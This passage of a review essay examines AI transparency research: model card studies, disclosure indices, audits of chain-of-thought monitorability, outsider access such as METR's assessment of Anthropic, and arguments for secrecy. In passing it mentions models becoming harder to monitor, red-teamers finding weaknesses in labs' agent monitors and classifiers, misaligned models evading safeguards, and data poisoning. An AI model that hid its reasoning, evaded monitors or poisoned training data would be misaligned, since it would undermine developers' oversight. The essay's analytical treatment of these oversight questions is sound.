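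Liang and colleagues also tested whether fuller cards make a difference. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards for 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. Each new card took about 40 minutes to write, and the cards averaged almost 600 words. The team posted them in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022.

The researchers compared each model's average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. They divided the figures by the model's own earlier average, so that a few very popular models would not dominate. They then compared the change with the change in 92 similar models that had received no new card:

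effect of the card = change in models with new cards − change in comparison models

In the second batch, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison models showed no significant change. In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving, and downloads of the comparison models were measured over the same holiday. It is therefore still unclear whether a better card attracts more users to a model, and even a clear rise in downloads would not show that users understood the model better.

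The time it took to write the cards may be the more useful result. If a Hugging Face employee could write a decent card in 40 minutes, presumably without having built the model, lack of time doesn't explain why so many developers left theirs empty.

*Model Cards Revisited* (2025) compared only ten model cards against AI ethics guidelines. The sample consisted of five cards drawn at random from 22 that earlier studies had praised, and five from the 30 models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Ten cards are few enough to read closely, but the sample can't show what is typical because half of it came from cards already praised.

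### The AI Transparency Atlas

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, read the documentation of five frontier models (Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5) and 100 model cards from Hugging Face. The frontier developers emphasised different things. OpenAI wrote the most about safety tests, including attacks on the model by several outside organisations. Anthropic gave the most detail about the behaviour of the whole system and also reported on the model's welfare. Meta gave more space to energy use and fine-tuning.

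The researchers counted 947 different section names across the cards. They used software to group names with similar wording, and found 97 names for information about usage, 52 for evaluation, 38 for training and eight for the licence. A person or program that checks for a fixed list of headings, such as "Intended use", may overlook the same information under another heading and wrongly record it as missing.

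From this reading, Mamirov and colleagues derived 11 recurring categories and graded each of the 100 cards on them as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% addressed safety evaluation and 60% addressed bias and fairness, though often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability. Comparing these figures with the 15% of cards that had an evaluation section in 2022 doesn't show that documentation has improved greatly, because the samples and the coding were too different.

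The researchers then built a scoring scheme. They combined the categories they had found with the EU AI Act's list of technical documentation in Annex IV and the subjects of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The result has eight sections worth 100 points in all:

| Section | Points | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25 | Jailbreaks (4), hallucinations (4), deception (4) |
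| Critical risk | 20 | Chemical, biological and nuclear risk (5), child safety (4) |
| Model details | 15 | Architecture (4), version (2) |
| Model data | 15 | Training dataset (7), processing (6) |
| Intended use | 10 | Main uses (5), uses to avoid (3) |
| Inputs and outputs | 6 | Inputs (2), outputs (2) |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5 | Hardware (2), energy use (1) |
| Risk mitigations | 4 | Risk mitigation (4) |

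The documents influenced which items are on the list, but the weights are the researchers' own judgement of what matters for oversight. Counting section names could not establish that cyber risk should carry five times the weight of energy use. These judgements affect the findings, but relying on them isn't a flaw in itself, since an unweighted index also depends on such judgements through the number of questions it includes on each subject.

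Mamirov and colleagues report that the biggest gaps are in safety. Across 50 models, developers lost 148 points for missing information on deception, 124 on hallucinations and 116 on child safety. Each of these items is worth four points per model, so developers could lose up to 200 points on each, compared with 50 on energy use. Ranking items by total points lost therefore tends to put the items worth the most points at the top. The safety gaps are still real, because developers lost between 58% and 74% of the available points on those three items.

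Some of the lost points may also mean little, because the 50 models included vision models and the scheme has no label for items that don't apply. A model that only labels objects in photographs can't deceive anyone in conversation, but it would presumably still lose the four points for deception. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had the highest total scores, at about 80%, although xAI had tied for last in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index.

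### The AI Agent Index

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks with limited supervision, for instance by operating a web browser or editing files. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They started with 95 candidates, found mainly by asking language models to search the web. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, usable for general tasks and able to take actions on its own. It also had to be popular or come from a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion. The final list has 12 chat tools, five browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

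The researchers chose the 45 fields in advance, after reviewing the previous year's index and talking to specialists. Annotators filled each field with a short free-text description, 14 words long on average, instead of the 1 or 0 that the Foundation Model Transparency Index would have awarded. For user approval in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, they wrote that the agent asks permission before it runs commands or edits files. The index has no total score, which makes it harder to summarize in a headline, but someone with a particular question can find the relevant facts without accepting anyone else's view of how much each one matters.

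Seven of the authors annotated the agents using only public material and ran no experiments on them. Each took certain categories of field across all 30 agents, so that one person judged every safety entry, for example, by the same standard. At least one other annotator then reviewed each entry, and they disagreed on only 37 of the 1,350. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's scorers disagreed more often, on about 11% of answers, but they scored from scratch, which is a much harder test of reliability than reviewing a finished entry.

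The annotators found no information for 227 entries, including 135 of the 240 entries on safety. This left 56% of the safety entries blank, compared with 8% of the others. The share of safety entries left blank was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat tools. Developers had published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and only four agents had their own system card. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one.

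A completed field may contain little about the agent itself. Four of Claude Code's eight safety entries refer to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the models the agent can run on. Under the annotation guide, tests of the underlying model count only if the developer puts them in proper context. The card has a section on misuse of agents, so the entries are defensible, but counting completed fields alone would overstate how much Anthropic has published about Claude Code.

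Developers' statements may also be wrong. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, publishes the names under which its software visits websites. The internet company Cloudflare reported that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers to get around blocks. Staufer and colleagues mention both, which is better than recording only the company's claim, but they ran no experiments of their own and so could not establish who was right.

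### Grading practices and disclosures

Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers what happens after a model's release. The non-profit, whose members include AI companies, reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports from or about 13 organisations. It looked for four practices based on its own earlier guidance: sharing information about usage, supporting research on effects on society, reporting incidents and policy violations, and sharing feedback from users.

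The report rates the progress that "practice leaders" and the rest of the field made between 2025 and 2026. The leaders made significant progress on usage information and moderate progress on the other three practices. The rest made limited progress on incidents and moderate progress on research and feedback. Their progress on usage information is rated limited in one table and moderate in another. A company that used to publish nothing can make significant progress and still tell the public very little.

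The report's findings about what companies disclose are more informative than its ratings. Partnership on AI concludes that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but doesn't know how common serious incidents and other harms are. For example, companies report child sexual abuse material that users upload or generate, but outsiders can't tell how often people misuse the models in other ways. A checklist that recorded only whether a company reports misuse would not have shown this difference. Companies also collect more feedback about security flaws than about wider safety concerns.

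In November 2026, Davies and Bearman published *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, an audit with a much narrower subject. It covers what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose about how well chain-of-thought monitoring works. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, and developers monitor it for signs of dangerous behaviour. Davies and Bearman read the companies' latest system cards and a year of research papers, and graded each company's disclosure on five indicators as full, partial or not reported.

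| Indicator | Grade for all three companies | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' access to the raw reasoning and details of the model's architecture | Partial | Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning for specific safety checks. Anthropic says it would generally try to share architecture details that are highly relevant to a risk assessment. |
| Whether people can read the reasoning | Partial | All three report evidence. Google DeepMind uses the kind of score that the audit recommends. |
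| Whether the reasoning reflects what the model actually computed | Partial | Anthropic and OpenAI report tests, but of different kinds. Google DeepMind has studied the question in research papers but does not report on it systematically in its safety reports. |
| How much harmful behaviour the monitor catches | Partial | All three report results, from different tests and set-ups. |
| How much the reasoning helps, compared with watching actions alone | Full | OpenAI began reporting this with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Google DeepMind compares monitors that see actions, reasoning or both. Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on one evaluation. |

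Before the grading, the researchers chose the five indicators from 21 candidates they had collected from the literature and from developers' own publications. One author scored each candidate from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and a colleague reviewed the scores. The researchers also consulted about ten specialists, but did not have several people score the candidates independently. Two of the criteria were how easily a developer could report the information and how realistic it was to expect developers to do so. A candidate got the top score for realism if some developers already disclosed the information. It is therefore not very surprising that at least one developer reports something on every indicator, which Davies and Bearman offer as evidence that the whole set is feasible.

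The three companies received identical grades, none of them "not reported", so only the descriptions distinguish between them. For example, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both received "partial" on whether the reasoning reflects the model's computation, even though Anthropic publishes scores in its system cards. Anthropic's "full" on the last indicator also seems generous, since the audit's usual reason for a partial grade is that a company reports on only one domain or by only one method.

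The audit also shows that companies sometimes publish unwelcome results. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors. But these statements rest mainly on private tests that outsiders can't repeat. Journalists have reported that GPT-6 Astra has a new architecture that lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed this.

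### What automation changes

Searching by hand is slow, and developers release new models every few weeks, so Mamirov and colleagues automated the whole process. For each item in their scheme, a program writes search queries, and a search service returns passages from model cards, technical reports, blogs and code repositories. Three language models separately label the information in these passages as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority label stands. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. At that price, researchers could score every new version of a model and notice when a company stops publishing something, and the team plans to do this.

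The team ran this system on many kinds of model but reports no comparison with human scorers, so its accuracy is unknown. The vote among three language models is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because all three read the same search results. If the search misses the right document, they will probably agree that the information is absent.

For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Wan and colleagues searched alongside an AI agent built on Claude 4 and compared its results with their own on each indicator for the six companies that had not written reports. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. The agent did better than the researchers for five of the six companies, and they tied for Alibaba, at 16 indicators each.

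The agent's performance depended heavily on the subject. It added information on three to 14 downstream indicators per company, such as those on rules for users. On the upstream indicators, which cover data and computing power, it added information on at most one indicator per company and missed information on as many as eight. Wan and colleagues think this is because upstream facts are usually in a few long documents that need careful reading, while downstream facts are scattered over many web pages. An automated study could therefore make companies look more secretive about training data than they are.

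Human searchers also made mistakes in this test, mostly by missing information. Specialists overlooked something on 13 of 100 indicators, so earlier studies that relied on people alone probably recorded some information as missing when developers had published it. But not everything the agent found would have changed a score, and people had to check all of it. The agent sometimes returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and Wan and colleagues found that telling the difference often took expert knowledge.

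Staufer and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.2, to check entries that people had already written. The model searched the web for evidence on each entry, proposed a corrected version and rated its confidence, and an annotator then verified its sources. This probably caught some errors, but the check was not independent because the prompt included the human's answer, which may have biased the model towards that answer.

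Automation also lets researchers collect far more than people could read. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a system that gathers published test results from leaderboards, shared databases and other sources. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and about 102,000 results. Before looking at the results, they reviewed 52 papers to decide what a good report should contain. They later refined the system by interviewing people who run or use evaluations.

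The system found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. In 180 cases where both developers and outsiders had reported results for the same model and benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had published a result. Reading one company's system card would not have revealed these patterns.

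The same system also produced a much less reliable figure. Reuel and colleagues report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation it should have. But the system takes its benchmark descriptions from a separate collection, which had entries for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Many fields for the other 424 were probably empty for that reason, however well their creators had documented them. The field for whether a benchmark or model is still maintained can be filled only if someone submits the information to the system, and nobody had. The 10.7% figure therefore partly measures how complete the system's own data is.

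### What a blank can mean

Brännström and colleagues' distinction between a missing answer and an unpublished one applies to these studies too. But a blank in a record of public documents can also mean that the researcher never found the page where the company described its safety test, in which case only a better search would fill it.

Staufer and colleagues handle this better than most. Their annotators wrote "None found" when a search turned up nothing, "None" when they had confirmed that something did not exist, and "Not applicable" when the question made no sense for that agent. "None found" describes only the search result, so it can be true even if the company did extensive testing. The distinction matters, for example, when they compare countries. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework. Two native Chinese speakers checked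 the coverage, so the team is less likely to have missed something in Mandarin. But the researchers warn that the other companies may have safety practices they don't document publicly.

Researchers can show companies the blanks and ask about them. Staufer and colleagues gave developers four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 agents received substantive comments. Companies were much more responsive to the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and their replies raised scores by almost ten points on average. This suggests that quite a few of the original zeros were for things companies had done but either hadn't written down or hadn't made easy to find.

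A blank is still good evidence of what the public can find out. If seven researchers and a language model with web access can't discover whether anyone tested an agent, a hospital considering buying it probably can't either. A poor search is also a less likely explanation when the blanks cluster in one subject. The agent index's annotators filled in 92% of the entries outside safety with the same methods, so they probably didn't overlook most of the missing safety information. Public documents can't show whether the developers ran the tests and didn't disclose them, or never ran them. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend repeating their audit with deeper access, for example through evaluators who work inside the companies.

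## How is outsiders' access measured, and when is secrecy justified?

Outsiders with access to a developer's systems can check what the developer has told them, and they sometimes discover things the developer doesn't know. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. David Rein of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. Even a thorough system card would not have listed them, because presumably nobody at Anthropic knew about them.

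Access is harder to score than disclosure. A developer either publishes the size of its training data or doesn't, but studies of access need a scale because an outsider may see half of a dataset for three weeks, under a contract that limits what they can publish.

### Access to data

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data transparency into levels according to what the developer provides. At level 1, outsiders get descriptions of the data, and at level 2 they get some form of access to the data itself. The table gives examples of questions that outsiders could and couldn't answer at each level.

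| Level | What outsiders get | A question they can answer | A question they can't answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Facts about the dataset, such as its size, its sources and how the developer filtered it | Does the developer say that it used personal data? | Is my medical history in the data? |
| 1b | Facts about the supply chain, such as vendors, licences, consent and data workers | Which firms does the developer say labelled the data? | Did the workers really get the pay that the developer reports? |
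| 2a | A yes or no on whether a particular document is in the data | Did the developer train on my novel? | How much of the data is in Swahili? |
| 2b | Samples, part of the dataset, or the instructions for generating it | What does the material for each phase of training look like? | What did the developer leave out of the sample? |
| 2c | The whole dataset for at least one part of training or testing | How much of the data is in Swahili? | Did the people who wrote it agree to its use? |

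The top level of access doesn't include everything below it. Anyone who holds the full dataset can work out its size, check whether it contains a particular novel and draw samples from it, so Shen and colleagues count 1a, 2a and 2b as part of full access, but they don't list 1b. A dataset of web pages doesn't show what a labelling firm paid its staff, so a union that represents data workers would learn more from the contracts than from the data.

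Descriptions are very hard to check from outside. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so a novel may have been in the training data even if its author fails to extract it from the model. Querying the model cannot show whether people consented or what workers earned. Shen and colleagues think challenges to such claims may have to come from consumers, workers or vendors who know the claims are false.

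Developers that release their actual training data can still mislead people by including material they never used or leaving out material they did. Researchers can test for false additions by comparing the probability the model assigns to the released text with the probability it assigns to text that was not used in training. Omissions are harder to detect because researchers can test only for sources they already suspect are missing, such as a particular book.

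Membership queries, at level 2a, could be quite useful for such limited access. An evaluator could submit test questions one at a time to estimate how many were in the training data, without seeing anything else in the dataset. No company in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index disclosed this overlap. The estimate would depend on how the search treats near matches, such as a maths problem with different numbers, and Shen and colleagues warn that overlap is a fuzzy concept. The evaluator would also need to control the search program, because if the developer runs it, outsiders have to take the yes-or-no answers on trust.

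### Access to models, records and staff

Access to models and to the companies behind them also comes in degrees:

1. Outsiders query the released model through the same interface as customers. They can test how it behaves, but the company can change it without telling them.
2. They test versions or components that customers can't get. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American governments' AI institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers. The testers found several ways around them, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.
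3. They get the weights. They can then run any test in private, retrain the model or study its internal workings.
4. They read internal records, such as unpublished test results or figures on computing power.
5. They question staff and use the company's internal tools.

These levels aren't cumulative either. A university laboratory that downloads an open model has the weights but can't ask the developer who approved the release, while an evaluator who spends weeks in the developer's offices may never get the weights.

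In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. "Employee-like" is the company's own description and doesn't necessarily mean full access, since employees of a large company can't open every file. A better grade would record which systems the evaluators could open, for how long, and what the company refused.

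OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors, but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Both companies chose which outsiders to admit. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. METR already had staff inside the company. An indicator based only on whether Anthropic lets third parties examine its models would miss this difference, so a study should record access separately for each evaluator and each model.

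### How open is an open model?

A scale of openness describes the access to a model that everyone gets. At the closed end, a company keeps the model for its own staff. At the next level, the public can use it through a chatbot or a paid interface. Further levels add the weights, then the training code, and finally the training data or enough information to reconstruct it. For most models that people call open, the developer releases the weights but not the training code or data.

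The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It asks developers for enough detail about their training data that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system, but doesn't require them to release all the data. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Firefox maker Mozilla, calls this detail the data recipe. In August 2026, Mozilla graded what sixteen notable open releases provide as "yes", "partial or gated", or "no", and found that none shipped the recipe.

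This finding is fairly strong evidence that "open" usually means downloadable, which is how Mozilla uses the word in the rest of its report. It is weaker evidence about what each release lacks, because the ten points Mozilla prints beside it come from the initiative's older definition for software. Those points cover matters such as redistribution and discrimination between users, but not training data. Mozilla also praises a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so a full release is possible, at least for a publicly funded project.

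Model weights are useful to researchers even without details of how the model was trained. For example, with the weights, researchers can directly measure the probability the model assigns to a given text, which they need to check a developer's claims about its training data.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The answer matters because a company whose models help build their successors might advance too fast for its safety work or any government to keep up. METR published its results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

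METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the METR team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

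METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score:

acceleration = growth rate of the score since October 2025 ÷ growth rate from March 2024 to October 2025

The result was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If this is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

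METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although some researchers saw signs that it soon could.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not publicly describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss, though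 it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

The redacted evidence might not have settled the question. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. But other specialists could have helped most with such ambiguous evidence. A reader who suspects that METR gave one internal measure too much weight cannot recalculate the result with that measure left out.

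Anthropic also limited the work itself. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed this too. Otherwise, few readers would have known to ask about the check.

### The earlier risk report

METR used the same access to review what Anthropic had told the public a few months earlier. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a redacted public version and a fuller private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares their wording. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

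One of Anthropic's leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of 1.97, according to METR's calculation from the numbers in the private version. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was arguably accurate, but it omitted the company's own doubt about whether the acceleration was above or below two.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if AI is a plausible cause. METR judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the report had understated the acceleration. It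 agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

This finding shows the value of access better than the estimate of the acceleration does, because nobody outside Anthropic could have learned from the public report that the company had expressed more doubt in private. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report on the same subject did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and insufficiently detailed questions.

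### Who became better informed?

METR's staff learned the most. The public learned METR's estimate, the ranges around it, the subjects of the redactions and the problem with the August report. Some readers drew further conclusions from this. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version and Anthropic's policy that the company had probably already crossed its threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

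A committee of the British House of Commons wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to learn more about the redactions. The company replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). It broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off. The committee's members therefore know no more than any other reader, although their job includes overseeing the country's AI policy.

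The main question for everyone outside METR is how far to trust it. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. This is a weakness of the arrangement, because it gives METR a reason to soften its criticism. METR's published criticism of two Anthropic reports suggests that it hasn't held back too much so far.

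Outsiders' access can also end before they can check whether a developer has fixed the problems they found. During a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has since patched those affecting its working systems, but METR has not verified this, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's statement.

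An index of public disclosure would barely reflect the episode at Anthropic. METR has now seen data on computing power, but the figures are still secret, so Anthropic's zeros for that subject in the 2025 index would stand. The August sentence about "a factor of 2" could count in Anthropic's favour as a disclosure, and a scorer with only public documents would have no reason to doubt it. Under Davies and Bearman's grades of full, partial and not reported, METR's assessment would probably get a "partial", the same as a vague paragraph in a system card. The AI Agent Index's short written entries would describe the episode better, because an annotator could write that an outside evaluator had examined internal data and could not publish most of the best evidence.

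The number of redactions is also a poor measure of outsiders' access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a shorter METR review from October, was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed it, but it redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR saw much more and Anthropic removed much more. A count of redactions would make the October review look more transparent, even though outsiders learned more from the November one. Studies need to record what evaluators saw separately from what they were free to publish.

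### Trade secrets and competition

Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. White's letter relies on the commercial reason and adds that the omitted material could accelerate other AI developers.

Charnock and colleagues examine such reasons in detail for internally deployed models, which they define as models that do privileged work inside the company, such as research, training or maintaining its infrastructure. For each type of information, they consider what outsiders would gain from it, what risks sharing it could create and how the developer could reduce them.

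| Information | What outsiders gain | What could go wrong | Suggested solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the internal model is related to a public one | Clues about what safety training it had | Rivals learn of a new training run early | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
| Share of computing power spent on running internal models | A sign of how fast research is being automated | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up too | Publish a rough or relative figure, and give details in confidence |
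| Benchmark scores | Warning of sudden jumps in ability | The tests are expensive and hard to run | Report at each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner |
| Tasks the model does | Knowledge of risky uses, such as producing training data | Rivals copy the company's methods | Publish a summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| How long it works without supervision, and how much of its work people review | An idea of how bad an accident could be | Critics and regulators take an interest | Give details to trusted outsiders |

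The last risk, public criticism, differs from the others because it could hurt the company but quite possibly benefit everyone else, for example if the company lets its model change the training code for hours without human review. Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully remove this concern, but argue that developers themselves benefit when such problems are found early. That may be optimistic in the short run. Still, embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy, because companies with worse practices have more to be embarrassed about.

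The competitive reasons for secrecy are stronger, but they don't justify everything companies tend to withhold. A description of an architecture detailed enough for someone to rebuild the model is clearly a trade secret. Anthropic withheld both that description and the number of parameters to one significant figure, a disclosure covered by the 2025 index. The case for withholding the number is weaker, because a rival would learn something about the model's scale and cost but not how to train it.

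The METR redactions fall somewhere between these. An estimate of how quickly algorithms are improving doesn't reveal the algorithms, but a rival could use a list of bottlenecks to choose which problems to work on. Slowing rivals down can also serve safety. If rapid progress is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive has argued, a report that helps every other developer catch up could increase the danger. This argument is harder to accept from a company that profits from staying ahead, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a given redaction.

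Dropping the check on computing power is harder to justify on these grounds. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing relative figures when the absolute ones are sensitive, and the split of computing power between capabilities and safety could be given as a single percentage. Rivals would learn a little about Anthropic's priorities from that figure and almost nothing about its methods. Even if Anthropic did not want to publish it, METR could have checked it in confidence.

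Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, made a similar distinction in a reply sent the same day as White's letter. Byrne recognised the case for keeping commercially sensitive material out of publications, but argued that it could still be shared in confidence with a parliamentary committee, and asked for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. White's stated reason doesn't really answer this, because information accelerates other developers only if it reaches them. Anthropic would have to argue that the committee might leak the report, which White does not do in the letter.

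### Security

A leak is a realistic risk. In a security update from August, METR (2026) described two incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. Two months later, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near-misses. Each additional organisation that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another target, and a parliamentary committee may be no harder to attack than METR.

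This favours inspection at the company's premises, on its equipment, as Anthropic has arranged for METR, over sending out copies. The same arrangement might suit a committee. Members or their technical advisers could read the report in Anthropic's London office and leave without a copy. They would still have to be discreet about what they had read, but reading it on site would meet most of the security objection.

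The security case for secrecy is strongest for safeguards. Charnock and colleagues note that adversaries could use details of a company's safeguards to evade them, as could a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend). For example, when Rein found weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring, it would have been reckless to publish the exact method of attack before the company had repaired them. Once they were repaired, publishing their number and severity would carry much less risk, and outsiders could still learn how well the monitoring had worked.

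Data poisoning is a narrower security concern. An attacker who knows which websites a developer will collect, and how it filters them, could plant text there to make the next model behave badly. This is a good reason for a developer not to publish its exact filtering rules, or its list of sites before it collects them. It isn't a good reason to withhold a dataset's size or mix of languages, which would hardly help an attacker. It also applies less to old data than to new, although many sites will appear in both. An attacker could also use membership queries to confirm that planted text had got into the dataset, so a developer could limit the number of queries or offer them only to approved researchers.

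### Privacy and legal exposure

Training data can contain people's names, addresses and medical details, so publishing the whole dataset could harm them. Shen and colleagues count access to anonymised data as one form of data access, but removing every personal detail from billions of documents is difficult, so a developer might reasonably refuse to release the full set. Privacy doesn't justify withholding a description of the data, though, because people need to know whether a dataset contains personal information before they can object to its use.

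Contracts can also prevent disclosure. A publisher that licenses its archive to a developer may insist that the price stay secret, and the 2025 index allows for this. But developers agree to these contracts, and could at least negotiate for the right to name their suppliers.

A developer that lists copyrighted books among its training sources gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, so its lawyers will advise against publishing the list. This is sensible for the company, and as long as courts disagree about when training on copyrighted work is lawful, even a developer that believes it acted legally has a reason to keep quiet. But the authors may have legal rights that they can't use without knowing whether their books are in the data. Secrecy saves the developer some legal fees if the training was lawful, but if it was unlawful, secrecy protects the developer by keeping authors from enforcing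 their rights. Membership queries would be a reasonable compromise, since a novelist could ask about one novel without the developer having to publish the rest of its list.

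## What do laws require developers to reveal, and to whom?

Laws can settle some disputes over secrecy by specifying what a developer has to reveal, to whom and by when. Each law therefore gives a working definition of transparency that is more practical than the broad wording of the EU's recital 27. Three American states have passed laws on frontier developers: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). Another California law, AB 2013, covers training data. The EU AI Act applies more widely, to general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out how their developers can comply.

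### Who has to disclose what

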